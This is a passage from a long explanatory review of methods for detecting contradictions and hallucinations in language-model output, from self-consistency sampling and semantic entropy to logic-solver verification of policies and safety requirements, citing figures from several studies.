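GPT-6 Sol did worse on contradictions that annotators had marked in step-by-step reasoning, missing 63% with a 7% false-alarm rate. The annotators' label also covered incoherent reasoning, so some of the misses may not be strict contradictions. Across the five types of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol gave 69% of its wrong verdicts a probability of at least 0.9, so raising the threshold would not remove most of its mistakes.

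### Impossible directions

Models that reason before answering have done far better on a more artificial test. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models contradictory lists of spatial relations between fictional places. A simple example would be that A is west of B, B is west of C, and C is west of A. Each model had to say where two of the places were relative to each other, or answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory.

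GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of 380 samples, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, detected it in 98.95%. Its predecessor o1-mini reached 91%, but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons step by step, reached only 58%. Lin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test, and a model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%. The fictional map in the main experiments has 20 places, which make exactly 380 ordered pairs, so the samples may all concern a single contradictory map.

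### Statements the model already takes to be true

A judge's own knowledge can interfere when it compares two texts. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that each of their four models had missed in the summaries. For every model, the most common type was a true statement that the source did not contain. For example, an article reported that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid, and the summary named the asteroid as Ryugu, which is correct but not supported by anything in the article.

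Two further tests suggest that the models accepted such statements because they had already learned them. Annotators turned each addition into a question and answer, and GPT-4o generally put the probability that the answer was true close to 1. Annotators then replaced the true additions with similar false ones, such as a different British city as the site of a protest. The source didn't mention these either, but the error was detected in 88.1% of cases. The models had apparently been checking whether a statement was true instead of whether the source supported it, which was the task.

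This evidence concerns additions. A summary that silently corrected a wrong date in its source would directly contradict the source, and a judge might overlook that for the same reason, but Peisakhovsky and colleagues did not test this case separately. A checker looking for contradictions within one text could make a similar mistake by reading a false sentence as the true one it resembles.

### Solving a case and checking it

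In most uses, nobody asks the model to look for contradictions. A person gives it some facts and wants an answer. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, studied what happens when those facts conflict. They started from 91 short cases in US federal income tax, each with a known correct amount of tax, and made two kinds of defective copy:

- In 78 copies, they removed a number that the calculation needs, such as the taxpayer's income.
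- In 108 copies, they added a sentence that contradicts a stated fact about marital status, filing status or dependants. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately in 2017, and the new sentence has them filing jointly that year.

Six models each received the relevant law, the case and the question, and had to return an amount in dollars, or a null value if the facts did not determine the answer. In a separate call, each model received the same material and only had to label the defect in the facts as "none", "missing" or "contradiction". Sadowski and Chudziak ran everything three times and counted an amount as correct if it was within 10% of the true one.

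| Model | Clean cases correct | Abstained, fact removed | Abstained, contradiction added | Gave the clean-case answer despite the contradiction | Flagged the contradiction when checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
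| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The four accurate models usually calculated an answer despite the contradiction. GPT-5 mini gave $6,621 for Alice's tax both with and without the added sentence. When asked to check the same facts, it identified that the couple was described as filing both jointly and separately. The other two models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and having to give a single number may have left them little room to work through the arithmetic. Their results are therefore useful mainly for testing whether the check works on weaker solvers.

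Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two calls into a "contradiction gate". The model solves the case as before, but if its own check returns "contradiction", the system discards the amount and abstains. With the gate, abstention on contradictory cases rose to between 71% and 83% across the six models. Accuracy on clean cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points, for GPT-5 mini, and did not fall measurably for three of the models. Among the accurate models, repeating the calculation and abstaining whenever three runs disagreed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. However, most of the models ran at a setting that minimises random variation, so more varied runs might have caught more.

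The gate's usefulness depends on how common contradictions are. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean cases. If 2 in every 100 real cases contained a contradiction, GPT-5 mini would raise about five false alarms for every one or two correct flags. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged none of the clean cases, but there were only 91 of them, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

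Detection rates also varied by type of contradiction. The accurate models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status, 78% to 83% of those over marital status, and 30% to 59% of those over dependants. In some dependant cases, the taxpayer has a child but, according to the added sentence, no dependants. Both can be true because a child counts as a dependant only if the child meets age and support tests, so some of these misses were reasonable.

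### Why solving hides the contradiction

Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops a calculation, while a contradiction gives the model two possible inputs and lets it continue with either. This explanation fits their results, but they removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, so the difference between the two cases could partly reflect the kind of fact they altered.

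The wording of the prompts may also matter. The checking prompt offered "contradiction" as an answer, but the solving prompt, as Sadowski and Chudziak describe it, mentioned only the possibility that the facts do not determine the answer. In the spatial test, Lin and colleagues asked for a solution and named inconsistency as a possible reply in the same prompt, and o4-mini nearly always gave that reply. A solving prompt that warned of conflicting facts might therefore close some of the gap without a second call, but the tax study did not include one.

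Warnings can also make a model object to inputs that have nothing wrong with them. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model told to challenge premises disputed 74% of questions with false premises but also 57% of sound questions. Without the instruction, it explicitly disputed none of the false premises. The tax models rarely made this mistake with the "contradiction" label, which they gave to 2.5% of clean cases on average. But they gave the "missing" label to 80% of clean cases, often because the description left out something like the taxpayer's age, so the gate ignores that label.

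The restricted output doesn't show how the solving call handled the conflict. A model that returned $6,621 may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected it and treated one sentence as a mistake, with no field in which to report that choice. The two cases produce the same number but need different remedies, since a comment field would help only with the second.

Other studies have observed models that notice a defect and then dismiss it. The judge in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* typically missed pairs of passages that differed in a single name or number. It mentioned the difference and then called it immaterial. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 approved a definition from which researchers had removed an essential condition, even though it had stated that condition in its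 own words while reasoning. Sadowski and Chudziak propose logging the tax models' reasoning to find out whether they do the same.

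## Contradictions between a model's own answers

A text with no internal contradictions can still contradict what the same model writes another time. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If Ana's assistant has no record of when the conference opens but gives a date anyway, the date may change from run to run. Asking the question more than once and comparing the answers can reveal the inconsistency without any outside source. The three best-known methods for this date from 2023 and 2024, and their original results are for models that are now obsolete.

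### Two sentences for one position

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, went through generated texts sentence by sentence. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman gives his date of birth as 15 August 1955 and his birthplace as the United States. The procedure has four steps:

1. A small program extracts a relation in three parts from the sentence: "He", "was born" and the details.
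2. ChatGPT receives the preceding text and the first two parts, and writes a new sentence that supplies the third. This time it gave the year as 1960.
3. A language model receives both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other, and then answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the model removes the conflicting information from the original sentence, which leaves only the birthplace.

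The blank in step 2 keeps both sentences on the same subject but lets the second differ from the first. Asking for a paraphrase worked less well because it allows too little freedom, and so did asking for any next sentence, which allows too much.

Mündler and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, and their detector reached an F1 of about 0.8. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of the contradictory pairs, which is a good reason to delete the disputed detail instead of choosing between the two versions. In the other 36.9%, only one sentence was false, and it could have been the new one, so the detector flags some correct text.

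### One answer against many samples

With SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), the user asks the model the same question several more times and checks each sentence of the original answer against every new answer. The intuition behind this method is that answers based on knowledge tend to be more consistent (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026).

A simple score for a sentence is the share of samples that do not support it. If 14 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence about a hotel's opening date, the sentence scores 0.7. Scoring each sentence shows which ones need checking, unlike comparing whole answers. But a sample can also fail to support a sentence because it doesn't mention the subject.

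### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the meanings of a model's answers are spread. "4 May" and "It opens on the fourth of May" should count as the same answer, although the words differ. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a fairly high temperature.
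2. An entailment classifier or an LLM judge compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if, given the question, each entails the other.
3. A program estimates the probability p(c) of each group c. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers. When the model reveals the probabilities of its words, the main version of the method uses those instead.
4. The program calculates the entropy, SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where the sum runs over all the groups.

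Suppose that ten answers about the conference fall into groups of six, three and one:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 5 May | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 6 May | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). For ten answers, it can range from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all have different meanings. The score is calculated for the question, so it is 0.90 whether the assistant finally tells Ana 4 May or 6 May.

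Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The errors were natural, although the models answered without the passages that would have made the questions easy. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, which treats every paraphrase as a different answer, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

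Longer texts need an extra step because a regenerated biography may cover a person's family when the first covered their career. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then computed the entropy of the original claim and newly generated answers to its questions, taken together.

### Asking whether a claim can be verified and refuted

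A model can also contradict itself when two different questions concern the same claim. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use one prompt that asks an LLM judge whether it can verify a claim and a separate prompt that asks whether it can refute it. They repeat each prompt and take the majority result, which gives four possible outcomes:

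| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | both | true |
| **Cannot verify** | false | neither |

The judge's answers contradict each other if it both verifies and refutes a claim. If it does neither, this suggests that its knowledge is incomplete. In one example, the judge could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whom one counts as the discoverer.

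A program that reasons from these outcomes needs a paraconsistent logic, which prevents a contradiction from proving unrelated claims. Suppose the judge returns "both" for "the conference opens on 4 May". Because the claim is true, "the conference opens on 4 May or Ana is allergic to penicillin" is also true. But the claim is also false, so in classical logic it follows that Ana is allergic to penicillin. The same steps would prove any other claim. Allen and colleagues applied a paraconsistent logic to 228 stated and 712 inferred facts about medicines. Ninety-two statements came out as "both", including an inference that opioids are not addictive, and they could still use the logic to reason about the rest.

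They also tested models from three companies on questions and answers from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT models gave "both" for 59.0% of claims on average and "neither" for about 0.1%. For Anthropic's Claude models, the figures were 19.6% and 30.4%. The GPT and Claude models dated from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Allen and colleagues interpret "both" as contradictory knowledge in the model. However, a model that tends to return whatever result it is prompted for would also give "both" often and "neither" almost never, as the GPT models did. The share of "both" clearly depends on the prompts. These averages come from one of three prompt styles and imply that "both" made up about 44% of outcomes across the six models, but the figure was about 31% over all three styles.

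Asking the two questions can be useful even if the verdict "both" is partly an effect of the prompts. For the larger models on SimpleQA, the verdicts "true" and "false" had an average F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.66 when the judge had to choose one of them. But the two-question method gave a definite verdict on only 58% of the claims, while the forced-choice judge answered all of them, so a fairer test would also let the forced-choice judge skip its least certain cases.

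### From disagreement to error

The sampling methods treat disagreement as a sign of error and agreement as a sign of truth. This depends on three premises:

1. Answers that the method counts as different really do differ in meaning.
2. The question has only one right answer.
3. When a model gets a question wrong, its wrong answers vary from sample to sample.

If the grouping is sound and there is only one right answer, disagreement between samples proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is a sign of truth only if the third premise holds, because otherwise a model could repeat the same mistake every time.

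The grouping can separate answers that agree or merge answers that conflict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. A looser rule would merge these answers, but it could also merge conflicting ones.

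In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that gave the year as 2021 when the correct date was 15 December 2022. They group answers by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists are. Two dates that differ by one digit may score as nearly identical.

Many questions have several right answers. One test question that Pawar and colleagues used asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that answers 6 in one run and 12 in another may be right both times. Its disagreement with itself is better evidence that the question is ambiguous than that the model is wrong.

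Changing the temperature does not reliably separate useful disagreement from harmless disagreement. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers that combine disagreement with word probabilities. When the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on a set of ambiguous questions, but rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that require combining several facts.

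### Errors that every sample repeats

The premise that wrong answers vary is the weakest of the three. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives with the same meaning in every sample. For each question, they generated 15 random samples plus the model's most probable answer, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers entailed one another.

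Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, comparing samples will miss a growing share of their mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from correct answers. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance. It can fall below chance because the repeated errors have an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors.

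This result follows partly from the definition, which selects exactly the errors on which the samples agree. Stronger evidence that these errors are hard to detect comes from a probe, a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.86–0.96 on errors that varied across samples to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones.

Farquhar and colleagues said that their method, semantic entropy, could not detect errors that a model makes consistently. They suggested that errors that vary between samples were a main category, since semantic entropy did better than methods that could in principle detect both kinds. That seems less true of newer models. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 for standard semantic entropy across seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, the samples were all grouped as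 having the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that a model got wrong.

Some of those groups probably contained answers that differed. The 99% figure comes from synthetic financial texts with easily confused names and numbers, where a small change matters a lot. On that dataset, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 with GPT-5.4, while a variant that uses degrees of similarity without sorting answers into groups scored 0.75. The scores for reading amounts from handwritten cheques were similar, at 0.50 and 0.77. In both cases, the samples contained useful disagreement that the grouping discarded. On two other datasets, the variant scored below 0.55.

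Rewording the question is another way to look for errors that persist. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small models each question in up to 30 wordings. They separated errors that at least one variation of the prompt or settings corrected from errors that persisted through every variation. They call the persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily.

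Seven detectors based on various signs of uncertainty missed 35.6% of the correctable errors and 34.2% of the persistent ones. This similarity is plausible because a model can be wrong under every wording and still give a different wrong answer each time, which comparing samples can catch.

For these two models, persistent errors fell from 36% of incorrect responses to 4% when some of the prompts invited the model to reply "I don't know", mostly because the model then expressed uncertainty. The remaining persistent errors were harder to detect, and the detectors missed 50.4% of them.

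### Key facts and combined scores

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, check an answer by asking short questions about specific details instead of generating the full answer repeatedly. Their program, ConFactCheck, picks out names, dates and numbers in an answer, and a small model writes a question for each. A language model answers these questions at low temperature, and an LLM judge compares its answers with the original one.

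In one example, the original text lists 1978, 1986 and 2006 as the years Argentina won the football World Cup. The new answer gives 2022 as the third year, so the program flags the dates. If the answers match, the program then checks whether the five most likely words at that point have nearly equal probabilities. If they do, it flags the fact anyway, because the match may be luck.

ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 language-model calls per question on one dataset, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. The best version of SelfCheckGPT was still more accurate in four of eight comparisons, while ConFactCheck was more accurate in three and they tied in one. The probability check could in principle catch a repeated error that the model produced with little confidence, but Gupta and colleagues don't report results separately for repeated errors.

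*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines four scores, including semantic entropy, while limiting the false-alarm rate. The method first computes the scores for 1,000 questions that the model usually answers correctly. For a new question, each score gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of those 1,000 questions with a score at least as high. A low p-value means the model's sampled answers disagree unusually strongly.

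The rule then sorts the four p-values. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, and leaving out a small safety margin, it flags the question if the lowest is at most 0.012, the second lowest at most 0.024, the third at most 0.036, or the fourth at most 0.048. The rule can therefore flag a question because of one extreme score or several moderately high ones.

With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, the four scores combined detected 57% to 71% of the problem questions in one dataset and 82% to 91% in another. The combination was more dependable than any single score, as some scores did well on one dataset and badly on the other. But all four measure disagreement between samples, so combining them cannot reveal an error that every sample repeats. The labels also favour such scores, because a question still counted as a problem when 17 of its 20 answers were right.

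Word probabilities provide some information when the samples agree. Pawar and colleagues built a score from them that reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. However, depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers whose samples formed a single group scored as more certain than a typical correct answer.

### Asking a second model

When a model repeats a mistake, another model may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore had a second model read each answer, trained another probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

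Some of the gain may come from using a larger model that has learned more of the answers. In one comparison, the best combination with a 72-billion-parameter second model gave no weight to the original model's activations. But 3-billion-parameter models also helped a 7-billion-parameter model a little, and greater knowledge would not easily explain that.

The probes require access to a model's internals, which commercial services rarely allow. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use only the generated text. They calculate three quantities from the similarity of answers, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning:

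- self-disagreement = 1 − (average similarity among the model's own answers)
- total uncertainty = 1 − (average similarity between its answers and those of other models)
- extra disagreement between models = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

If Ana's assistant answers 4 May every time, its self-disagreement is 0. If the average similarity to other models' answers is 0.4, total uncertainty is 0.6, all of it from disagreement with the other models. A method that used only the assistant's own samples would not detect this uncertainty.

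Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. In the 5% of cases where a model agreed with itself most, models disagreed with each other significantly more when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. This difference shrank as self-disagreement increased, so comparing models helped most where repeated sampling was weakest. Total uncertainty also predicted errors better than self-disagreement did with the same total number of samples. It worked best on tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

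How often models share errors is still unclear. The 9.6% overlap is for a single pair of models, one much larger than the other. Models from different companies often learn from the same websites. If a widely copied page gave the wrong opening date for Ana's conference, they could all answer 4 May, and taking more samples or adding more models would not reveal the mistake.

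## Contradictions proved by a logic solver

Suppose Ana's travel plan contains four claims about money:

1. The flight costs £700.
2. The hotel costs £600.
3. The flight and the hotel together cost no more than £1,200.
4. The conference dinner costs £60.

The first three claims conflict because 700 + 600 = 1,300, but any two of them are consistent, so comparing pairs would miss the problem. An SMT solver can find it because it calculates whether a whole set of logical and arithmetic constraints can hold at once, without relying on a language model.

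This takes two steps. First, a language model translates the claims into constraints, here with f, h and d for the three prices:

f = 700, h = 600, f + h ≤ 1200, d = 60

The solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, it returns "satisfiable" and the values. Here it returns "unsatisfiable", which means no such values exist. It can also return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory by itself. The smallest core here is the first three constraints, so Ana can ignore the dinner. Changing any one of the three could remove the conflict, but the solver cannot determine which is wrong.

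A solver can also test whether a claim follows from others. It adds the claim's negation to the other claims, and if the resulting set is unsatisfiable, the claim must be true whenever the others are. For example, f = 700 and f + h ≤ 1200 entail h ≤ 500, because adding h > 500 makes the set unsatisfiable.

### A leave policy and five verdicts

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. The main example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* is a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave:

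isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 → eligible

Language models extract such rules from the policy document in advance, along with a list of variables, each described in plain English. When an employee asks a question, models translate the exchange into premises P, usually the facts in the question, and a claim C, usually the chatbot's answer. The solver tests these against M, the policy rules. The conditions in the table come from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, which describes the same service.

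| Verdict | Condition | Facts in the question | Answer on eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | full-time, 18 months | yes |
| Invalid | M and P entail not-C | full-time, 18 months | no |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither | 18 months | yes |
| Impossible | M entails not-P | "I'm full-time and also part-time" | yes |
| Translation ambiguous | too few translations agree | full-time, "2 years" | yes |

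The service tests for "impossible" before "valid" and "invalid", because contradictory premises entail every claim and its opposite.

When the verdict is "satisfiable", the solver returns two scenarios, one in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. In the table's example, the employee might be full-time and eligible in one, and part-time and ineligible in the other. Comparing the two shows which condition is missing, so this verdict can be used to detect incompleteness as well as uncertainty.

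A full-time employee with eight months' service is a harder case. If the chatbot tells her that she is eligible, the answer looks wrong, but the verdict is only "satisfiable". The rule makes some staff eligible and leaves everyone else open. When tenureMonths is 8, its condition is false, so the formula is true whether or not she is eligible. The answer "no" would get the same verdict. Most readers would probably take the policy to exclude newer staff, but the solver can use that only if someone adds the reverse rule:

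eligible → isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12

With both rules in place, "yes" becomes invalid and "no" becomes valid. The open-world assumption also applies here, so the policy's owner must state explicitly that the list of eligible staff is complete.

The last verdict concerns whether the models agree on the translation. The service has three models translate the exchange independently, and a solver compares the meanings of the results. By default, all three must agree. They might not if the variable's description is just "How long the employee has worked", because one model could convert "2 years" to 24 months while another records 2. AWS recommends stating in the description that years should be converted to months.

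An "impossible" verdict can also reveal a conflict between rules. An and colleagues describe two rules that their system extracted from an airline's refund policy. One denies a refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and the other grants a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. When a test question involved someone denied boarding on a flight that operated, the solver returned both rules. The translation had failed to treat special circumstances listed later in the policy as exceptions to the first rule.

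The solver's scenarios can expose mistakes that a judge misses. In another of their examples, a senior citizen asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in low season, and a chatbot answers no. Admission with the usual senior discount costs $35.75 including tax. However, buying $15 of credit for $9 lowers the discount but brings the total to about $35.34, so $35.40 is enough. The solver found this counterexample, while two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

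### How often the verdicts are right

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these, 186 were defective, nearly all because the researchers had removed a condition, reversed an answer or merged contradictory answers. They ran each item three times and counted how often each method approved an answer as valid.

| Method | Defective answers approved | Correct answers approved |
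|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Solver, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |

The main result is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which means that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and the strictest version of the service withheld approval from about 85% of the correct answers. An and colleagues consider this acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do more harm than sending an answer back for revision. However, the methods in the table differ in how readily they approve answers. An LLM judge with a threshold strict enough to approve only 15% of correct answers might also have approved fewer defective ones, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the solver.

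The language models had produced these policy rules without human correction. In a separate test on the airline's policy, people spent several hours revising the rules. On 62 test items, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. About a third of the items had not been used in the revision.

### Four audits of safety requirements

A solver can also check a set of rules before anyone asks about them. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested the program VERIMED on 64 published safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of people with kidney failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas that use a shared list of 85 variables.

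Most requirements have the form pᵢ → qᵢ, where pᵢ is a condition and qᵢ is what must then happen. For example, if the machine is delivering a bolus (a single dose of fluid) and the volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm must activate. Let C be background facts, such as that flow rates cannot be negative. Let M be C together with all the requirements, and M₋ᵢ the same set without requirement i. VERIMED sends the solver four kinds of query:

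| Audit | Query | Meaning of "unsatisfiable" | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global consistency | M | the requirements contradict each other | none |
| Vacuousness | C ∧ pᵢ | the condition can never arise | 0 of 39 |
| Violatability | C ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | nothing could break the requirement | 0 of 64 |
| Redundancy | M₋ᵢ ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | the other requirements already enforce it | 2 of 64 |

For requirements that must hold unconditionally, the last two queries use the negation of the whole requirement in place of pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ, and the vacuousness audit does not apply.

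One of the two redundant requirements is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the machine always meets the second requirement, the first never applies. But deleting the first would remove the alarm needed if the machine fails to meet the second. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for a person to review the requirement. Similarly, in the other case, one requirement sets a range for the conductivity of the dialysis fluid and another covers what happens outside it.

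A global consistency check can miss conflicts between rules. The two airline rules would pass all four audits, even though they conflict for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated. The solver can satisfy both rules with a situation in which no such passenger exists. A query exposes the conflict only if it assumes the conditions of both rules at once, as the test question did.

Hall and Eiers also made 256 altered requirements with planted errors, based on types of fault reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. VERIMED detected 249 of them (97.3%) by comparing each altered formula with the original and using the solver to find a situation that one allows and the other forbids. This shows that the formulas are precise enough to reveal small changes, but an auditor looking for natural errors has no correct original to compare with.

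In a second experiment, Hall and Eiers rewrote each of the 64 requirements to contain a fault, one at a time, and had the model translate the new wording. Comparison with the original detected 63 of the faults. The global consistency audit detected none, because every altered set remained consistent. For example, one alteration reversed the required response when the dialysis fluid is too cold, which is dangerous but doesn't contradict any other requirement.

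When the solver finds a problem, giving the model a witness (a concrete situation that shows the problem is real) helps the model correct it. On 65 questions about what the machine must do, the solver accepted 55.4% of final answers when the model could retry without feedback, 80.0% when the model was told which requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when it was also given a witness. The solver checked these answers against the translated requirements, so the accepted answers are correct only if the translation is.

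### What a proof covers

If the formulas mean the same as the text, any contradiction the solver proves is also in the text, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. If the prices in Ana's plan were for two travellers and the £1,200 limit was per person, a translation that dropped those details would make the solver prove a contradiction that isn't in the plan. A translation can also hide a real contradiction by using two variables for the same thing, such as tenureMonths and monthsOfService.

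The solver does not check text that the models leave untranslated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service can return "valid". It will probably list the fake note among the premises it could not translate, but an application that reads only the verdict would miss that warning.

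Some sentences can be correctly translated into more than one logical formula. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book. VERIMED looks for such ambiguity by translating each requirement several times.

For these reasons, *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) treats a reasoning step that fails the solver's check as unverified rather than wrong. The study also took a random sample of 50 of the 1,075 steps that passed, compared each step with its formula, and labelled the translation as faithful, weaker, stronger or otherwise changed.

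### Translating the formula back

People can review translations by hand, but this is slow for a long policy. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate part of the work with a round trip:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
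3. In a third call, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false.

On 150 Texas traffic rules, the two formulas matched for 44.7% of rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.3% with GPT-5.2. When they didn't match, a model tried to identify the faulty step and redo it. After up to three rounds of this, the share rose to 85.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 82.7% with GPT-5.2.

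Matching formulas do not prove that the first translation was right. Suppose the model drops "full-time" from the leave rule and produces tenureMonths > 12 → eligible. Step 2 turns this into "Anyone with more than 12 months' service is eligible", and step 3 turns that sentence back into the same formula. The check misses the error because both later steps are accurate. Using a different, flawless model for those steps would not help, since neither step uses the original rule. Using the same model throughout adds a further risk, because it may mistranslate the English in step 3 just as it mistranslated the original.

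Amrollahi and colleagues therefore also used an entailment classifier to compare the original rules with the English versions. Across all their repair experiments on traffic and wildlife rules, it labelled about 16% of the pairs as contradictory or unrelated when the formulas matched, and 29% when they did not. The classifier makes mistakes on legal text, so neither figure is an error rate. In a small blind check, one of the researchers judged that 13 of the 14 translations that passed the round trip were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that failed. A mismatch was thus more often a false alarm than a sign of a bad first translation, although 11 cases are very few.

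*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives clearer evidence. It planted mistranslations by altering correct formulas, for example by adding a negation or reversing an "if–then". Round trips with small language models rejected only 22% of the faulty formulas on one set of simple sentences and 16% on another. On longer sentences, they rejected nearly every formula, catching 98.8% of the faulty ones but accepting only 0.9% of the correct ones. Stronger models would probably handle the longer sentences better, but they would not help with errors that a faithful round trip preserves.

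Clark and Katz's own method, FOL-Proof, avoids the problem by checking the language model's formula against the original sentence. A hand-built computer grammar of English produces the sentence's possible readings, fixed rules turn these into formulas, and a solver checks whether the model's formula matches any of them. FOL-Proof abstains if it cannot complete the analysis. In three tests, it rejected every planted mistranslation and no correct translations.

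When the method filtered answers to three sets of reasoning problems, every answer it passed was correct, but those answers covered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. A single unconfirmed sentence blocked a whole problem. The sentences were also much simpler than those in most policy documents, and Clark and Katz needed separate conversion rules for each type of material.

Amazon's service also goes back to the original text, which three models translate independently. This catches an omission unless all three models make it. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, combines translations by two models with expert review, but its creators warn that shared misreadings may remain.

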